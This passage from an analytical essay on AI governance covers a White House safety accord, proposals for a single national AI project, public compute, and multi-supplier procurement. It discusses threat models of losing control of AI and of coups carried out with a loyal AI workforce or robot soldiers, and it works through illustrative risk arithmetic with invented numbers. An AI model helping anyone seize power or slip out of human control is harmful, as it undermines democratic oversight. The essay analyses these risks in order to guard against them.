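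Customers abroad have less protection from either power. Constantin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military uses, so a European developer that refused to allow one would have to rely on its contract, much as Anthropic did.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter said that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

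The companies could therefore have auditors for a month before anyone settles the minimum standards. Companies this large can easily hire an auditor, so meeting the first deadline would be weak evidence that the accord works. Better evidence would be that the auditors can examine parameters and training data, that they publish their findings, and that a company can't dismiss them for what they find.

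Supporters in the safety camp could reasonably prefer an imperfect audit in January to a better law that Congress may never pass. A zero-trust advocate would reply that auditors tend to please whoever hires them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing, and collapsed the next year after a large accounting fraud. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord would be more useful if it led to a similar board for AI.

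A president can also pressure companies even though the accord has no penalties. Anthropic made its commitments to the same administration it was fighting in court. Companies in that position may keep their promises, but they may also agree to things the president wants that are unrelated to safety.

### One government project

Some people in the safety camp would go beyond regulation and have the state lead AI development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would bring the leading companies into a single national project, and thought it should. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

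Racing each other discourages American companies from running long safety tests, and a single government project would end that race. Governments have more experience than companies in guarding secrets from foreign spies. Voters can also remove a president but not Anthropic's founders.

Davidson and colleagues still advise governments to avoid centralising AI unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against a coup if they do centralise it. They think a coup is significantly more likely when only one project develops the most capable systems. Officials could also use secrecy to keep critics out. Harry Truman was vice-president for nearly three months but learned the Manhattan Project's purpose only after he became president in 1945, years after Soviet spies had learned it.

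Whether someone favors a single AI project depends partly on how likely they think each disaster is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project would halve the chance of losing control of AI but raise the chance of a coup from 2% to 8%. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 30% would see the overall chance of disaster fall from 31% to 22%. Someone who puts it at 10% would see a slight rise, from 12% to 13%. Two safety researchers could therefore agree about the risk of a coup and still disagree about the project.

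Critics in the ethics camp also object that a government project would probably hire or absorb some of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips. The result could resemble the fusion scenario, with public money added.

### Public compute and other counterweights

A government could instead own computing power and let others use it. California passed a law in 2025 to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and start-ups. A public cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $2.6 billion a year to rent at $3 an hour per chip. It could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, in about two weeks. Universities and parliamentary auditors could then train and test large models without a company's permission. But the cluster would have only 2% as many chips as Google had at the end of 2025, so it would be much more useful for checking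 powerful companies than for competing with them.

Members of the ethics camp disagree about such plans. Ganesh Sitaraman, who also argues for structural separation, wants the government to build and own AI models so that it depends less on contractors. AI Now wants a programme of public innovation "without AI at the center". In 2021 it warned that a proposed national cloud for AI research might rely on the largest technology companies and so strengthen them.

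AI Now puts more hope in organised workers and local campaigns. Protests led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile, and a council that controls land and water has power that an AI model can't easily replace. But a developer can often build elsewhere, and work that employees oppose can move to another company. After the 2018 protests, which Meredith Whittaker helped to organise, Google did not renew its contract to analyse drone footage, but the software company Palantir took over the work. Unions can also support others who resist. Anthropic (2026) listed the American Federation of Teachers among its supporters in the Washington case. Workers would do well to secure limits on AI in their contracts while employers still need their labour.

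Courts and legislatures can bind both companies and governments, but only if officials obey them. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures within a month and struck them down within six. She also found that the Pentagon had ignored checks that Congress had written into the law, including a requirement to brief lawmakers. She could discover this because officials had left emails and memos. An executive or president who relied on a loyal AI workforce might leave much less evidence, so legislators would need to require records of what government AI systems do.

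Davidson and colleagues recommend buying government AI from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how many of them an abuser needs. Suppose each supplier has a 70% chance of refusing an illegitimate order, regardless of what the others do. If a president needs only one willing supplier, the chance of finding one rises from 30% with a single supplier to 83% with five. If the president needs at least three of the five, the chance of finding enough is 16%.

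Buying from several suppliers could therefore make it harder to seize a country with robot soldiers, as long as no supplier controls enough robots to succeed alone. It does much less to prevent mass surveillance, because one company's model could search everybody's records. Hegseth's remark about his other suppliers illustrates the problem. A limit on surveillance would have to bind every supplier, and only a law can do that.
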